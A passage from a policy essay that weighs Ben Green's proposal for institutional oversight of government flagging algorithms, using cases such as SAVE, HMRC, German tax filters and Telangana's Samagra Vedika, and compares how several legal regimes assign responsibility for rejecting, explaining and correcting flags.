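Much of the research behind Green's third step concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but many flags concern facts that an official can look up. An adjudicator can compare a birth date with a regulation in a minute, and Utah's staff removed most of SAVE's flags just by checking records. The argument is therefore weaker for document checks than for child protection. Even in child protection, the evidence is mixed. Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode many wrong scores, and social workers in the later Colorado trial did at least as well with the tool as the algorithm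 would probably have done alone.

A defender of human review can also object that review can be worthwhile even if it is unreliable. If reviewers in the running example catch 60% of the 300 wrong flags and mistakenly clear 10% of the 200 correct ones, they spare 180 people but miss 20 bad claims. That may be better than acting on every flag. Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone either, so the dispute is about whether imperfect review is enough to justify using a tool.

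Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in a public report that the algorithm suits the task. If staff are to oversee it, the agency would need evidence that they can do so, first from experiments on ordinary people and then from experiments on practitioners. An elected council or another public process would have to approve the report, and the agency would have to monitor how staff used the algorithm afterwards.

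Under the proposal, a trustworthy algorithm could also do most of the work on decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no role in decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped them. On this view, software is well suited to checking the age rule in a disability decision, but the adjudicator should decide whether to treat someone a few months short of 55 as 55.

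This would clearly improve on a rule that only requires a person to be present. It fits the evidence that the same score can have different effects in different offices. But approval before use would not have prevented HMRC's failure, because staff moved the payroll check after a board had approved the data sharing. Institutional oversight needs a rule that approval lapses when the agency changes the tool or the work around it, including who reviews the flags and what records they can see.

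Institutional oversight also depends on front-line work. Germany's tax law provides for a random sample and a standing process for reviewing the filter, which is close to what institutional oversight should include. The results were still unreliable because local officials hadn't examined the random cases properly. A strong committee can't make up for weak reviewers if its figures come from them. The agency has to pay for enough of the reviewers' time and have other experts repeat some of the checks.

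A small council may not be able to judge an experiment, and a long approval process could delay a correction that stops wrongful suspensions. An agency could limit the delay by allowing emergency changes that only remove flags, then reviewing them fully afterwards. A change that adds flags or removes an upfront check would need approval first, because it can harm people before anyone has measured its effects.

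### Who rejects, explains, changes and answers

The rules and Green's proposal divide responsibility in different ways:

| | Air passenger ruling | German tax law | US memorandum | Green's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reject a flag? | The unit's reviewer, whose result outranks the software's | The official who examines the case | Not specified, beyond "suitable" oversight | Staff, if evidence shows they can do it well |
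| Who must explain? | The unit keeps records, and the deciding authority ensures that the person can understand how the criteria work | Officials document their checks, but details of the filter may stay secret | The agency, in an impact assessment | The agency's leaders, in a public report |
| Who can change the tool? | The unit, with the police and other authorities | Federal and state working groups | The agency, with a reassessment after major changes | The agency, once the public process has approved the tool |
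| Who answers to the citizen? | The authority that decided, in court | The tax office that issued the assessment | The agency, through review or appeal | The agency's leaders, through the public process |

None of these rules expressly forbids an agency from requiring staff to give reasons only when they reject a flag, as Telangana did. The passenger ruling comes closest to treating acceptance and rejection equally, because units must document every individual review, whatever its result. A law could go further and require at least as much explanation for accepting a flag as for rejecting it.

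A reviewer can explain why they accepted a flag, but often can't explain why the tool raised it. At the Allegheny hotline, staff who tried to work this out were sometimes wrong. The tool's owners and the official therefore have to share the duty to explain. The owners should supply the facts and the rule or main factors behind each flag, and the official should tell the citizen what evidence supported the decision. The official should not have to invent an explanation for the flag if the owners can't supply one.

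Reviewers should not be able to change the tool on their own, since one person's mistake would then affect everyone, but they need a right to make the tool's owners look at a problem. This is easiest where reviewers and owners work for the same organisation, as in a passenger unit, and harder where an agency has bought the tool, or where its reports pass through another level of government, as in Texas. A contract or data-sharing agreement could set a deadline for answering reports and let the agency stop acting on a category of flags until it gets an answer.

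Citizens need one body to complain to, and the natural choice is the one that stopped the payment or cancelled the registration. That body should have to correct its decision even if another organisation supplied the wrong flag. Otherwise a voter can be caught in a dispute like the one over SAVE. The body could recover its costs from the tool's owner, which would give the owner a financial reason to fix the tool.

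This doesn't excuse a reviewer who ignores clear evidence. The officials in Hyderabad who refused Bee a second time, after she had disproved the match, should answer for that refusal. The people who ran Samagra Vedika should answer for linking her husband to another man's car, and the officials who set the rules should answer for making it easier to accept that link than to reject it.
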